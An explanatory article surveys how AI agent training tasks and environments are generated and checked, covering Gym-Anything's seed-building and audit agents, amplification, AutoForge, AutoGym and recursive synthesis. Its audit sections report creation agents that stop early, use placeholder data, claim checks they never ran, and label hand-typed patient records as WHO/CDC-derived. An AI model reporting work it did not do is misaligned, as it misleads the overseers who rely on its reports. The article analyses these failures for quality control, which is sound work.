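# Automatically generated tasks for AI agents: execution-verified seeds, amplification, and the problem of task quality

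## What an agent task is made of, and why tasks are now generated

An AI agent is a language model that operates software. It reads a screen or the output of a command, picks an action (a click, a few keystrokes, a line of code), sees the result, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of steps. Developers train agents on tasks, which are pieces of work in some program, each with a way to score the attempt. Until about 2025, people wrote most of these tasks by hand. Since then, language models have written a growing share of them, and in many systems they also build the software environment.

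### The parts of a task

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) includes a small example that uses Aerobridge, a program for managing flight plans. The agent has to add up the flight time, in minutes, of an operator named SkyHigh Surveyors in October 2023 and save the total in a text file. Two flights count, one on 5 October from 10:00 to 10:45 and one on 12 October from 14:00 to 15:30, so the answer is 45 + 90 = 135 minutes. The records also include distractors, which are flights by another operator or in another month that the agent must leave out.

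They write a task as

$$T = (E_{s_0}, p, V)$$

Here $E$ is the environment, which is software running in a sandbox that keeps the agent's actions from affecting anything outside. The start state $s_0$ consists of the files, records and running programs present when the agent begins. The instruction $p$ is written in ordinary language, and the verifier $V$ is the program or model that scores the record of an attempt. The notation has no symbol for the reset, which returns the sandbox to $s_0$ before each new attempt.

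Each of these parts can fail. The environment has to run, because no agent can pass if Aerobridge hangs on a setup screen. The start state has to contain both the two flights and the distractors. Without the distractors, an agent that mistakenly adds up every flight in the database would also get 135, and the mistake would go undetected. The instruction has to be specific enough. If it omits the unit, 2.25 (hours) is a fair answer, but a verifier that checks for 135 will reject it. The verifier has to accept every right outcome and nothing else; in this task it accepts anything from 133 to 137 minutes. The reset has to delete the last attempt's text file, or the task will already be done when the next agent starts.

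Several of these faults are mismatches between two parts that each look fine alone. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a task with nearly the same triple (problem, environment, verification system). It defines task quality by correctness, meaning the absence of critical flaws among the three, and difficulty, meaning that the task must not be trivial.

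Industry usage is looser than the notation. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for the research group Epoch AI, describe the line between "environment" and "task" as fuzzy. One spreadsheet environment might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly holds just one. The flight program is like the spreadsheet environment, since a single installation can support any number of questions about its records.

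### Two ways to train on a task

The simpler way is distillation. A strong model, the teacher, attempts the task, the verifier scores the attempts, and developers train another model, the student, to imitate the accepted trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, or rollout. Aggarwal and colleagues ran their teacher up to four times on each of roughly 10,000 tasks and collected about 2,000 successful trajectories, so at least about four in five tasks produced no trajectory for the student to imitate. Distillation needs only one good trajectory per task. Barber and Denain report that this makes it practical where good attempts are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get.

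Reinforcement learning (RL) does without the teacher. The model attempts the task several times itself, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely and those in its worse attempts less likely. "Better" needs a baseline. An older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward and compares each attempt with the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the baseline is simply the average reward of a group of attempts at the same question. If $G$ rollouts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

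$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in a rollout if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that eight rollouts attempt the October-flights task, and that two save the right total and earn 1 while six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives that one number to every token the model wrote in the rollout, so a successful attempt's wasted clicks get the same push as its useful ones. If all eight rollouts earn the same score, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing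 from the task on that pass. (In *DeepSeekMath* the group was much larger, 64 outputs per question.)

The reset matters so much for RL because the eight scores in the formula are comparable only if all eight rollouts began from the same state.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used GRPO with simple rewards for correct final answers and for keeping to an output format. Their model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They concluded that the key was a supply of hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. But a competition problem comes with its answer and needs no software, so it consists almost entirely of $p$ and $V$. An agent task also needs $E$ and $s_0$, which take much of the labour.

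### Why tasks are in short supply

Somebody has to install the program and fill it with the kind of data a working user would have, such as annotated CT scans for a radiology tool, or transaction histories and vendor accounts for a business-management system. Somebody then has to think of tasks and write the grading. Aggarwal and colleagues say that this often takes weeks of expert effort for one application. *Skill2Env* (2026), which describes another generation system, says that building the parts by hand for each task scales badly, partly because they depend on one another. In the flights example, moving one flight to November would make the answer key wrong.

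Market prices give some idea of the cost. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a single task, with $20,000 as a rare extreme. A replica of a website costs about $20,000 by one published estimate, and an interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace chat program. There is demand at these prices. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that the nine-person company had reached mid-eight-figure annualized revenue by selling finance environments to AI labs.

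Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint, since labs still spend much less on environments than on computing. The interviewees complained instead about quality control. One founder said that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Buying cheaper tasks doesn't help much either. The company Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing per task during RL training, so a defective task bought for $200 could waste twelve times its price in computing.

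Generated tasks look much cheaper than human-made ones, though some of the comparisons overstate the difference. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own cost of $0.60 per trajectory with 4.4 human hours, or $8.80 to $110, for a task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. This range implies wages of $2 to $25 an hour. The comparison is also not like for like, because an OSWorld task comes with its own evaluation script, whereas AgentSynth relies on a language model to judge the results. But even at the $2 wage, an OSWorld task costs nearly fifteen times as much, and the gap is far wider at the prices that labs pay.

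### From text instructions to whole environments

The method of generating many tasks from a few came from work on text tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 instructions that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. At every step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it write new ones, then inputs and outputs for them. A new instruction entered the pool only if its overlap in wording with every existing one, measured by ROUGE-L, was below 0.7. This produced 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

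One of the team then checked 200 of the examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was correct in only 58%, and every part of the example was valid in 54%. Training still worked, and the team suggested this may have been because most of the faulty examples were partly right or at least had the right format. This is somewhat reassuring for imitation learning, but it is little evidence about RL, where a wrong answer key would reward wrong answers. The examples also couldn't be tested by running them, because a text instruction has no start state that can fail to load, so errors of this kind show up only when someone reads the example.

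In 2025 two projects generated tasks inside existing software environments. In one, *Learn-by-interact* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote instructions from a program's documentation and then attempted them. Models at the time failed often, so many trajectories didn't match their instructions. The team rewrote those instructions to fit what the agent had actually done, a step they call backward construction. They did this for every stretch of consecutive steps, including the whole trajectory. A ten-step attempt has 55 such stretches. In OSWorld, 1,125 raw trajectories became 19,688 examples, and 11,782 of them survived filtering, which included a check that two models both had to approve.

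Training on data from this pipeline raised the score of Codestral-22B, a model with downloadable weights, from 4.7% to 24.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, but only to 10.2% when the rewriting was switched off. The team generated a separate data set for each benchmark's environment, so these gains are in environments the training data covered. Each example pairs an instruction with a matching trajectory and has no verifier of its own, so the data is enough for imitation but provides no reward for RL.

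Xie and colleagues also worked in OSWorld, but built their tasks forwards. One agent proposes a simple subtask, another carries it out, and a third judges the result from screenshots. The next subtask starts where the last one ended. If an attempt only partly succeeds, another agent rewrites the subtask's description to match what happened. Finally, a model merges the subtasks into a single instruction. The agents that built the task handled one easy subtask at a time, but an agent that receives only the merged instruction has to plan the whole sequence. They made over 6,000 tasks this way, and human raters judged 91% of a sample of 100 to be feasible and realistic.

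Both pipelines needed an environment that somebody else had built, and OSWorld covers nine applications, none of which manages flights. The next step was therefore to generate the environments too. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), one agent synthesized 1,827 environments, with tasks, for RL, and another built tens of thousands of coding environments from bug reports and their fixes on GitHub. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) then released an open pipeline, Agent World Model, in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. A model first generates a scenario, such as an online shop, and ten tasks a user might want done there. It then writes a database with the tables those tasks require, sample records, the tools through which an agent reaches the database, and checking code. If something fails to run, the error message goes back to the model, up to five times. The pipeline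 produced 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks, at about $57 in model costs per hundred samples. To save money, the team tolerated errors of up to 10% at each stage.

### Real software, replicas and simulations

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of such systems and sorts the code-based ones by their starting material. Task-driven synthesis builds an executable environment around existing data. SWE-Gym, for example, packages issues from 11 Python repositories with the software needed to run them. Real-world-driven synthesis starts from websites, operating systems, games and other working systems. De novo synthesis starts from a few examples or none. The survey presents this as a progression towards greater freedom, but warns that relying less on real data risks bias relative to real situations. That risk may be getting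 too little attention. Nearly every code-based system in the survey's tables checks correctness in some way, but far fewer check fidelity, meaning resemblance to the real thing.

What responds when the agent clicks matters a great deal for training. In a real-software environment, the actual program runs in the sandbox, so its behaviour is real, but a person or an automated process has to install it and find plausible data for it. A generated replica is code that a model wrote to imitate a program or service. It behaves consistently, but its accuracy is limited by what the model learned about the original. In a model-simulated environment, there is no program, and a language model invents each response as the agent acts.

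Simulation is the most flexible of these and probably the most awkward for RL. Wang and colleagues, who built Agent World Model, object that simulators hallucinate and may need another model call at each step. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) adds that RL becomes unstable if the same action in the same state brings different responses. Under GRPO, two rollouts could then earn different rewards because of chance variation in the simulator rather than anything the agent did. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* therefore uses a fixed mapping for each task, so that identical tool calls always get identical responses.

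Replicas also have problems. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", where vibe coding means letting a model write a program without much checking. This problem is more pressing when replicas are cheap to produce. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for agents, treats the number of environments as something to scale up alongside model size and the volume of trajectories. It cites a project with more than 45,000 coding environments in which performance on a bug-fixing benchmark rose steadily with the logarithm of scale.

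At that volume nobody can inspect every task by hand, so developers have agents do much of the inspection too. In the pipeline that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes, one agent sets up the container, the tests and the task description, tries them out, and removes traces that would give away the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task. A final agent reads their trajectories alongside the environment and looks for factual errors, mismatches between the description and the grading, and ways to cheat.

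## Seed tasks built by an agent that runs the software

A seed task is one of a small set of carefully built tasks that a cheaper model later uses as patterns for many more, so a mistake in a seed can spread. Gym-Anything, the system behind the October-flights task, uses its most expensive agents at this stage. One agent gets a program running in a sandbox, and another inspects the result. A third agent then works in the running program and writes roughly five seeds. Aggarwal and colleagues did this for 200 programs, including tools for medical imaging, astronomy and digital forensics.

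### Three scripts instead of a snapshot

In earlier benchmarks such as OSWorld, a person usually set up the operating system by hand and saved a snapshot of the virtual machine. A snapshot is hard to inspect, and changing one detail requires repeating the manual work. Gym-Anything replaces the snapshot with a configuration file and three scripts that run in order. The install script installs the program and its dependencies, the configure script adds settings and realistic data, and the task-setup script prepares the start state of one task. For LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, installation takes a single command, the configure script downloads a sample spreadsheet, and the configuration file specifies the operating system and resource limits.

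All tasks for a program share the install and configure scripts, so a new task needs only its own setup script. The library also saves the machine's state after each script and can restart from there. One type of virtual machine can also save its memory, with windows open and services running. Restoring it between attempts takes about three seconds, while a reboot takes two to five minutes.

The scripts also help with quality control. They turn building an environment into a coding job, and they leave a text that another agent can read.

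### The creation agent and its evidence

The creation agent is Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a command line, Python and a way to operate graphical programs. Its prompt is about 800 lines long, requires real data from public sources and sets out seven phases. The agent reads the library's code, looks up how to install the program, studies similar environments from earlier runs, makes a plan and writes the files. It then tests the environment interactively, taking a screenshot, acting on what it sees and taking another. Finally, it runs everything again without the saved states.

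On its own, the agent often does this badly. It stops early, fills the program with placeholder data, leaves it at a setup wizard instead of the main screen, or reports checks it never ran. Aggarwal and colleagues speculate that the model loses track of its instructions after hundreds of thousands of tokens. One simple remedy is to prompt the agent again when it stops, telling it to reread the guidelines and complete whatever it skipped. The team found that this corrects many omissions.

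The other remedy is to require the agent to supply evidence: screenshots of the running program and of each task's start state, a file of database queries and file checks for each task, and the output of the script that collects an attempt's results for grading. A screenshot can show that the program crashed even if the agent wrote that it worked.

A log for Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps, shows what such evidence looks like. The task concerns a study-planner app with a half-finished feature for offline use. The app has nine deliberate bugs in seven files, and the solver must fix them all and get the app to build. The creation agent's evidence includes:

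- screenshots of Android Studio with the project open;
- a listing of more than 46 files, none of them empty;
- a check that no result file remains from an earlier attempt;
- a fingerprint of each of the seven buggy files, against which a later check can detect changes;
- confirmation that all nine bugs are present.

The log ends with twelve checks, and the environment passes all of them. One check is whether the operations the task needs are possible. The evidence is a failed build, in which the build tool starts and then stops at an error that one of the planted bugs should cause. This is good evidence about the start state, but none of the twelve checks involves a repaired app. If the sandbox had a tenth, unplanned fault that would stop the build later on, the log could look the same.

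### An auditor with instructions to distrust

A second agent, the auditor, then examines the evidence. It has the same tools and file access as the creation agent and differs only in its prompt. It is instructed to ignore all code comments, since they may be there to mislead it, and to prefer screenshots to verbal claims. It must check that the task description is clear without giving away the method, that the start state matches the description, and that the data is real and challenging enough. A missing screenshot of the start state counts as the most severe fault. The auditor writes a report, the creation agent fixes what it can, and a new round begins.

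According to its documentation, Gym Anything's released tool, *creation_audit*, defaults to one initial pass, one reminder and two audit rounds. Each audit round uses a fresh auditor that never sees the creation agent's reasoning. A run takes between 30 minutes and several hours per program.

Some corrections between rounds were essential. One task used PEBL, a toolkit for psychology experiments, and told the solver to respond with the arrow keys. The experiment accepts only the two shift keys, so nobody who followed the instruction could have completed a trial. The auditor found the contradiction in the creation agent's screenshot, and the next version told the solver to use the keys indicated on screen. For SeisComP, an earthquake-monitoring program, the environment worked but the evidence folder was empty. By the second round, the folder held screenshots of the program with data on a real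 earthquake, and the auditor confirmed the earthquake's details against the US Geological Survey's catalogue.

The most common finding was that task descriptions listed every menu and button, which left the solver little to work out. In Graphite, a monitoring tool, the creation agent replaced such a list with the goal, which was to add a particular metric and smooth it with a ten-point moving average.

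The auditors' severity ratings are less dependable than their findings. In an audit of Odoo, a business-management program, two screenshots that should have shown the sales pipeline showed an empty form. The auditor rated both faults critical, one of which concerned the start state, but still passed the environment with "moderate issues". The acceptance rules require every item to pass.

Creation agents pass lessons from one environment to the next through a shared memory, a folder of notes that they can all read and extend. For example, one agent discovered that a web platform made of several services had to finish starting before its interface could open. It wrote this down, and waiting for the services became the default for all later web platforms. Another agent periodically condenses the notes, because agents miss details when the notes get very long.

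Aggarwal and colleagues also checked by hand that every environment launches, but a launch on one system is weak evidence about another, because setup scripts that download files and wait for services can easily fail elsewhere. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team and the XLANG Lab on a model that operates computers, describes an outside attempt to run the collection, in which 97 environments worked and 100 failed. Of the failures, 29 needed Windows or Android images, which isn't really a fault in the environments. The other 71 were Linux setups that failed or never finished, mostly because of service timeouts and setup errors. Excluding the Windows and Android cases, 97 of 168 environments ran, or 58%.

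### When the same model builds and audits

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether the auditor should be a different model from the builder. On 10 programs, they compared self-audits, done by the model that built the environment, with cross-model audits, done by a different model using the same prompt and checklist. Both found all the critical issues, but the cross-model audits found an average of 2.1 more issues per environment, mostly of low or moderate severity.

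The clearest example is OpenELIS, a program for managing medical laboratories. The creation agent had filled it with patient records, and comments in the agent's script attributed the data to patterns from the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control. The self-audit rated the data "GOOD" and noted that the names suited the countries where laboratories use OpenELIS. The cross-model audit examined the script and found that the patients were a list typed directly into the code, with no outside source. It also found that a laboratory test for creatinine, which one task apparently needed, had come up as "Not found" when the script loaded the data.

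Both audits found the program's worst fault, a task to validate laboratory results in a system that contained none. So a self-audit seems able to catch a task that obviously can't work. It is worse at checking plausible claims about data, even when its prompt forbids it to trust comments.

This weakens the team's claim that separating the two agents removes "any self-confirmation bias". A separate session of the same model still accepted the false comments in OpenELIS. The team also lists Claude Opus 4.5/4.6 for both building and auditing, so the 200 environments apparently went through the less thorough kind of audit. The average of 2.1 is only a rough guide to what those audits missed, because it counts the issues that auditors raised and the team gives no figure for how many a person confirmed.

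Other developers separate the roles more strictly. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a pipeline for training computer-use agents, pairs a generator with a discriminator and puts an information barrier between their processes. A further filter removes faults that appear only when agents attempt the tasks, which an auditor with screenshots can easily miss.

### Writing the seeds

Once a program works, a proposer agent, again Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, writes the seeds. Its guidelines cover realism (whether somebody would need the task done), difficulty (whether it takes a long series of steps) and diversity (whether the seeds use different functions of the program). The agent has to run the program, find or generate suitable data, work through the interface and check the resulting state. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that a model that only writes text can't do this reliably. Without execution, setup scripts refer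 to files that don't exist, data is in formats the program can't read, and some instructions are impossible from the given start state.

Each seed is a folder with a description, a setup script, a script that collects the results, a verifier and a readme. The documentation for Gym Anything's *propose_and_amplify* tool describes a session in which the agent reads notes from earlier task-writing, inspects the environment, writes five seeds and receives one reminder to recheck its work.

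The documentation lists no audit at this point, but suggests that the user run one of the new tasks afterwards as a sanity check. The independent audit therefore seems to cover the environment and the sample tasks that the creation agent wrote with it, while the seeds depend mainly on the proposer's own testing. The guidelines also complicate that testing, because difficulty is one of their three aims and a task of several hundred steps is much harder to test by completing it than a short one.

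### Starting from a solution

Two other systems start with a solution and then write the task, rather than writing a task first and testing whether it works. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written descriptions of software tools, such as a function that finds a customer's ID by name. A language model designs a database for these tools and writes Python code for each one.

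The tools then become points in a graph, with an arrow from one tool to another if the model judges that the first tool's output could serve as the second's input. Random walks along the arrows yield thousands of tool sequences. To make harder tasks, the model merges sequences, removes redundant steps and inserts reasoning steps, such as adding up the prices that an earlier tool returned.

Next the model fills the database with values, which gives a start state $S$, and drafts a user's request. It uses the draft to supply the arguments for each tool, and the tools run in order on $S$. The database that results is the target state $S^*$. Finally, the model rewrites the request so that it sounds natural and contains only the information needed. If a solver's attempt ends in state $\hat{S}$, the reward is

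$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{S} = S^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The solver may take any route, as long as the database ends up in state $S^*$. This state is certainly reachable, because a sequence of tool calls has already led to it from $S$. Cai and colleagues made 1,078 tasks in 10 environments this way.

The remaining weak point is the link between the request and the target. Suppose a customer has two orders, the executed sequence cancels one of them, and the rewritten request no longer makes clear which. A solver that cancels the other order has acted reasonably but scores 0. The run can't reveal this fault because it happened before the request had its final wording. The run also used generated code, so it is weak evidence of how a real shop's software behaves.

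*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) goes further by writing the solution and the checks before the environment exists, in a plan called a blueprint. The blueprint specifies the information a solver needs, the conditions a correct answer must meet, and the distractors, which are misleading records that must still leave a valid route to the answer. The system checks that the solver will be able to discover everything the question leaves out before building the database around the blueprint.

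In the main example, an invented purchasing manager named Marcus Caldwell asks whether "our APAC vendors" (suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region) are hitting the mark this quarter. The blueprint's solution is to select the region's metals suppliers for the third quarter of 2026, calculate their share of on-time deliveries, and compare it with the target in a policy table. The distractors include eight deliveries by suppliers that moved to another region, twelve with a retired product label, and a target of 85% that applies to a different measure. The 96 relevant deliveries also don't fit on one page of the log, which shows only 50 rows at a time.

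The system then runs the solution's logic on the finished tables. It finds 78 punctual deliveries out of 96, or 81.25%, against a target of 90%, so the suppliers fall short. The answer key comes from this calculation, not from a number the model proposed while writing, so a table with 77 punctual deliveries would have produced a key of 80.2%. This avoids the fault in the flights task, where moving one flight to November would leave the answer key wrong. The checks also cover more than the final verdict, because a solver that used the wrong target of 85% would still correctly conclude that the suppliers fall short.

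Noronha and colleagues' results suggest that testing is still necessary, although they say the blueprint makes solvability a requirement of construction instead of something to test later. In the harder of two configurations, 280 of 350 candidate tasks survived three rounds of repair, and the system discarded the rest as inconsistent or unverifiable. Some tasks had looked hard before the repair only because they were broken. Human inspectors then checked all the remaining tasks.

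The answer to Caldwell's question counts only metals suppliers, because metals are his responsibility, but the question doesn't mention metals. Unless the solver can find out who is asking, a figure for all suppliers in the region would be a fair answer. AutoGym includes a validation pass that looks for other equally defensible answers, but that pass depends on a judgement about what the question means, which computing the answer key precisely can't settle.

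### What "execution-verified" means

Aggarwal and colleagues describe their tasks as "execution-verified". The term fits all three systems, but each ran something different, so a usable definition has to include the claim being tested. A task is execution-verified for a particular claim if a person or agent ran the software from the task's start state and observed a result that supports that claim.

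| What ran | In the flights task | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The setup scripts | Aerobridge opens, with both flights and the distractors in its records | The start state exists |
| Separate operations | The flight list opens, and a test file saves | The needed functions work one at a time |
| A complete solution | An agent finds both flights, adds the times and saves 135 | At least one route leads to the goal |
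| The solution and the verifier | The verifier receives the saved file and accepts it | The verifier accepts at least one correct attempt |
| Wrong attempts and the verifier | The verifier rejects a total that includes a distractor | The verifier catches that particular mistake |

The Gym-Anything audit requires roughly the results in the table's top two rows. Under its checklist, a task needs enough evidence that it is feasible from start to finish, but "showing full task completion is not required". The creation agent sometimes completed a task. For one Odoo task, it supplied a screenshot of the celebration that appears when a salesperson marks a deal as won. But the team acknowledges that it didn't solve every task from start to finish and can't guarantee that all of them are solvable.

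The paper is also unclear about what the auditor itself ran. According to the main text, the auditor launches the environment if necessary, but according to an appendix, it only reviews the evidence from someone else's run, without running anything again.

AutoForge executes a complete solution, but in generated software. AutoGym executes the solution's logic on the finished data, which shows that the data contains the answer. This doesn't show that a solver can reach the answer with the available tools. Evidence for that has to come from the blueprint check and later attempts by agents.

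Partial runs can succeed much more often than complete ones. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) tests whether agents can set up the software that published research code needs. Depending on the agent, a check of the GPU software succeeded for 79.5% to 93.2% of projects, but the project's own program ran on a single GPU in only 41.9% to 48.8% of cases. Many environments looked ready because packages were installed and a GPU was visible, and the faults appeared only when the program ran. By analogy, a seed that opens on the right screen may still fail at step 150.

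### From "it ran" to "it is worth training on"

Developers run seeds because they want tasks that are worth training on. To get from the run to that conclusion, they need four premises:

1. The task is solvable from its start state, with the information that the instruction and the environment provide.
2. The verifier grades it correctly, accepting attempts that complete the task and rejecting those that don't.
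3. It represents work that matters for the agent's intended use.
4. Its difficulty suits the agent that will learn from it.

Running a seed task gives partial evidence that it can be solved. It exposes tasks that can't be started, and an attentive auditor can find contradictions such as the one over the arrow keys in PEBL. In Visallo, a program for investigators, three of five tasks relied on data that no setup step had loaded, and both kinds of audit found the problem. A complete solution by the agent that built the task is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that a solver could succeed with only the instruction and the screen, because the builder also knows which records it planted and what it meant by the instruction.

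A successful run is much weaker evidence that a task is graded correctly, because it can show at most that the verifier accepts one good attempt. One task in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, asked for the number of DNS queries in a file. The instruction gave "19" as an example of the format, and 19 was also the correct answer, so a solver could pass by copying the example. The program ran, the data was real and the start state was right, and a successful run of the intended solution would not have revealed the problem. The auditor found it by reading the instruction. The Android Studio task has a similar complication, since four of its nine bugs are logic errors, such as swapping the question and answer on a flash card. An app with such errors can still build, so a successful build doesn't prove that the solver has fixed everything. The Gym-Anything audits also didn't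 test grading, since their instructions allowed placeholder verifiers and the system builds the checklists used for grading in a separate step.

Running the software reveals little about whether a task represents work that matters. OpenELIS runs equally well with invented patients and with real data. Real data doesn't guarantee realistic work either. Although the Wireshark files were official samples, they held only 35 to 92 packets each, enough for a tutorial but far less than the traffic on a company network. To judge whether a task matters, a developer has to compare it with what people do in their jobs.

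One task in the same Wireshark environment was too easy. It asked which address had sent the most data in a file with only two addresses, so a guess would be right half the time. Claude Opus would succeed in a test run, and the flaw would go unnoticed. That success would also be little evidence of how the learner would perform, since the learner in Gym-Anything's own training experiment was a far smaller model with 2 billion parameters. GRPO needs attempts with differing scores, and the only way to find out whether a task produces them is to have that learner, or one of similar ability, attempt it several times.

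## Amplification: from a few seeds to thousands of tasks

Five seeds for each of 200 programs make only 1,000 tasks. Gym-Anything's proposer could write more, but each session requires an expensive agent to operate the software. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore give the seeds to a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Pro, which writes new tasks without running anything. They call this step amplification.

### How Gym-Anything multiplies its seeds

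The amplifier receives the seeds, including their scripts, as worked examples. It writes one task at a time, and before each new task it receives the instructions for all the earlier ones, because otherwise it tends to repeat itself. Gym Anything's documentation describes two passes. The first produces a specification for each of 75 tasks, and the second turns each specification into files, including a setup script and a verifier.

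The tasks then pass through two filters. The first compares them by meaning and discards near-duplicates. The second launches each remaining task and takes a screenshot of the start state. Gemini 3 Flash, a model that can read images, then checks whether the screenshot fits the task's instruction. If Aerobridge had crashed at the start of the October-flights task, this filter should detect it.

With 80 tasks for each of 200 programs, there were 16,000 candidates. The final collection has 12,103, or 76% of them.

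To find out what the seeds contribute, the team had tasks written for 10 programs with and without seeds, launched them all, and had a vision model check whether each start state matched the task's description. It matched for 88.9% of the tasks written with seeds and 55.2% of those written without, so the failure rate was four times as high without seeds. If the rate with seeds held for all 200 programs, bad start states would account for roughly 1,400 to 1,700 of the 3,900 missing tasks. Most of the rest were presumably near-duplicates.

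The team also compared the tasks themselves for three of the programs: Firefox, the astronomy program AstroImageJ, and Moodle, a platform for running courses. With seeds, a Firefox task might ask the agent to act as an investigative journalist, research several real websites, and organize the findings. Without seeds, the tasks tended to demonstrate browser features, such as exporting a website's security certificate, which takes little more than a click on the padlock and a download. Tasks generated with seeds took 50 to 80 steps, compared with 30 to 50 for those generated without. Setup scripts written with seeds also did more, such as downloading Hubble images or filling a database, while those written without seeds often just opened the program at a web address.

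However, the Moodle tasks stayed fairly realistic without seeds, perhaps because the model had seen a lot about Moodle in training. One Firefox task written without seeds had a 140-line setup script that built a whole system of security certificates. So the model can write tasks like these without seeds, but not reliably.

The experiment doesn't show why the seeds help. The gain might come from the proposer's testing, or simply from having good examples to copy. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with equally detailed examples that had never been run, which the experiment did not include.

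The 88.9% also refers only to the start state. Aerobridge could open on the right screen while one of the October flights was missing from its database, or the verifier could expect 153 minutes instead of 135, and the task would probably pass. The check doesn't measure whether an agent can finish the task or whether the verifier grades it correctly. (Some other systems use stronger filters, in which an agent attempts the task.)

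An amplified task uses the same install and configure scripts as its program's seeds and imitates their file format, data preparation and standards for a good task. The instruction, start data and grading code are new, and nobody has tested them beyond the first screen. An error in a seed can therefore recur in many amplified tasks. If the Wireshark task that gave away its answer as a formatting example had become a seed, the amplifier could easily have copied that flaw into many of its 75 tasks. The first-screen test would not have caught it, because the tasks would all have launched normally.

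The released tool can also spread errors through its list of seeds. It adds the names of generated tasks to this list before unpacking the tasks into folders, and later runs use them as examples too. A second run can therefore imitate tasks that nobody has launched.

### Recursive synthesis: the solution grows first

Reusing generated tasks as seeds is less risky if each generation of tasks has to pass a test first. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this idea. Its tasks take place in a terminal, where an agent types commands instead of clicking. The method started with 639 tested tasks and produced 37,484 new ones in fifteen rounds, using accepted tasks from each round as seeds for the next.

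In every round, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro inspects a seed and picks one of 40 kinds of extension that the seed's files and tools allow. It plans the change, including the shortcuts that the new verifier must reject. Then it lengthens the reference solution, adapts the environment to run it, extends the verifier to check the new results, and finally rewrites the instruction. A fresh sandbox runs the solution and then the verifier, and a candidate that fails gets a limited number of repairs. Before accepting a task, the system also checks that the instruction or the files specify everything the verifier requires.

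A small pilot tested both the order of writing and the reuse of accepted tasks, using the share of candidates that passed validation, averaged over three rounds:

| | Always starting from the original seeds | Reusing accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction first | 41.8% | 55.0% |
| Solution first | 65.9% | 74.1% |

Writing the solution first made the larger difference. This makes sense, since an instruction written first may require something the software can't do. Writing the instruction last avoids this because it describes work the solution already performs. The percentages are rough, though. The two columns should agree in the first round, when there are no accepted tasks to reuse, but they differed by two to four points.

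A child task keeps most of its parent's content, and in round 15 only about 18% of the text of a typical solution was new. The sandbox runs the old and new steps together, which makes this the most thoroughly tested of the methods described here. But a solution written by the task's own builder can succeed even if the instruction is insufficient. The instruction also has to cover more in later rounds. Between the first and last rounds, the median number of checks in the verifier rose from 17 to 57, while the median instruction grew only from 85 to 122 words.

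A seed whose solution crashes can't spread its error far, because the whole solution runs again in every round. An error that the solution and the verifier share is more dangerous. Suppose a seed asks for the number of entries in a log, its solution counts the header line by mistake, and its verifier checks for the same wrong number. The seed would pass every sandbox test, and so would its descendants, which could carry the wrong count for fifteen rounds. The method limits how many descendants one ancestor can have, and no original seed accounted for more than 0.77% of the tasks in any round.

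In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a terminal agent with RL on 15,000 of these tasks, after a language model had audited them for flaws the sandbox can't detect.

### AgentSynth: easy steps, hard task

AgentSynth, the system that chains subtasks in OSWorld, has no library of seeds. It starts with a screenshot of the desktop and a randomly chosen persona (a short description of an imaginary user) and generates a simple task that this user might want done. An agent gets at most ten steps for each subtask.

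The merged instruction leaves out the individual steps, which are available only to the agents that built the task. Suppose the subtasks are to look up a museum's opening hours, enter them in a spreadsheet and save the sheet as a PDF. A solver told only to prepare a visitor's guide as a PDF has to work out all three steps itself.

Xie and colleagues can set a task's difficulty by choosing how many subtasks it combines, from the first alone to the first six. From level 1 to level 6, the average task length rose from 5 to 45 steps and the average number of applications from 1.2 to 3.3. The success rate of the agents they tested fell from 18% to 4%.

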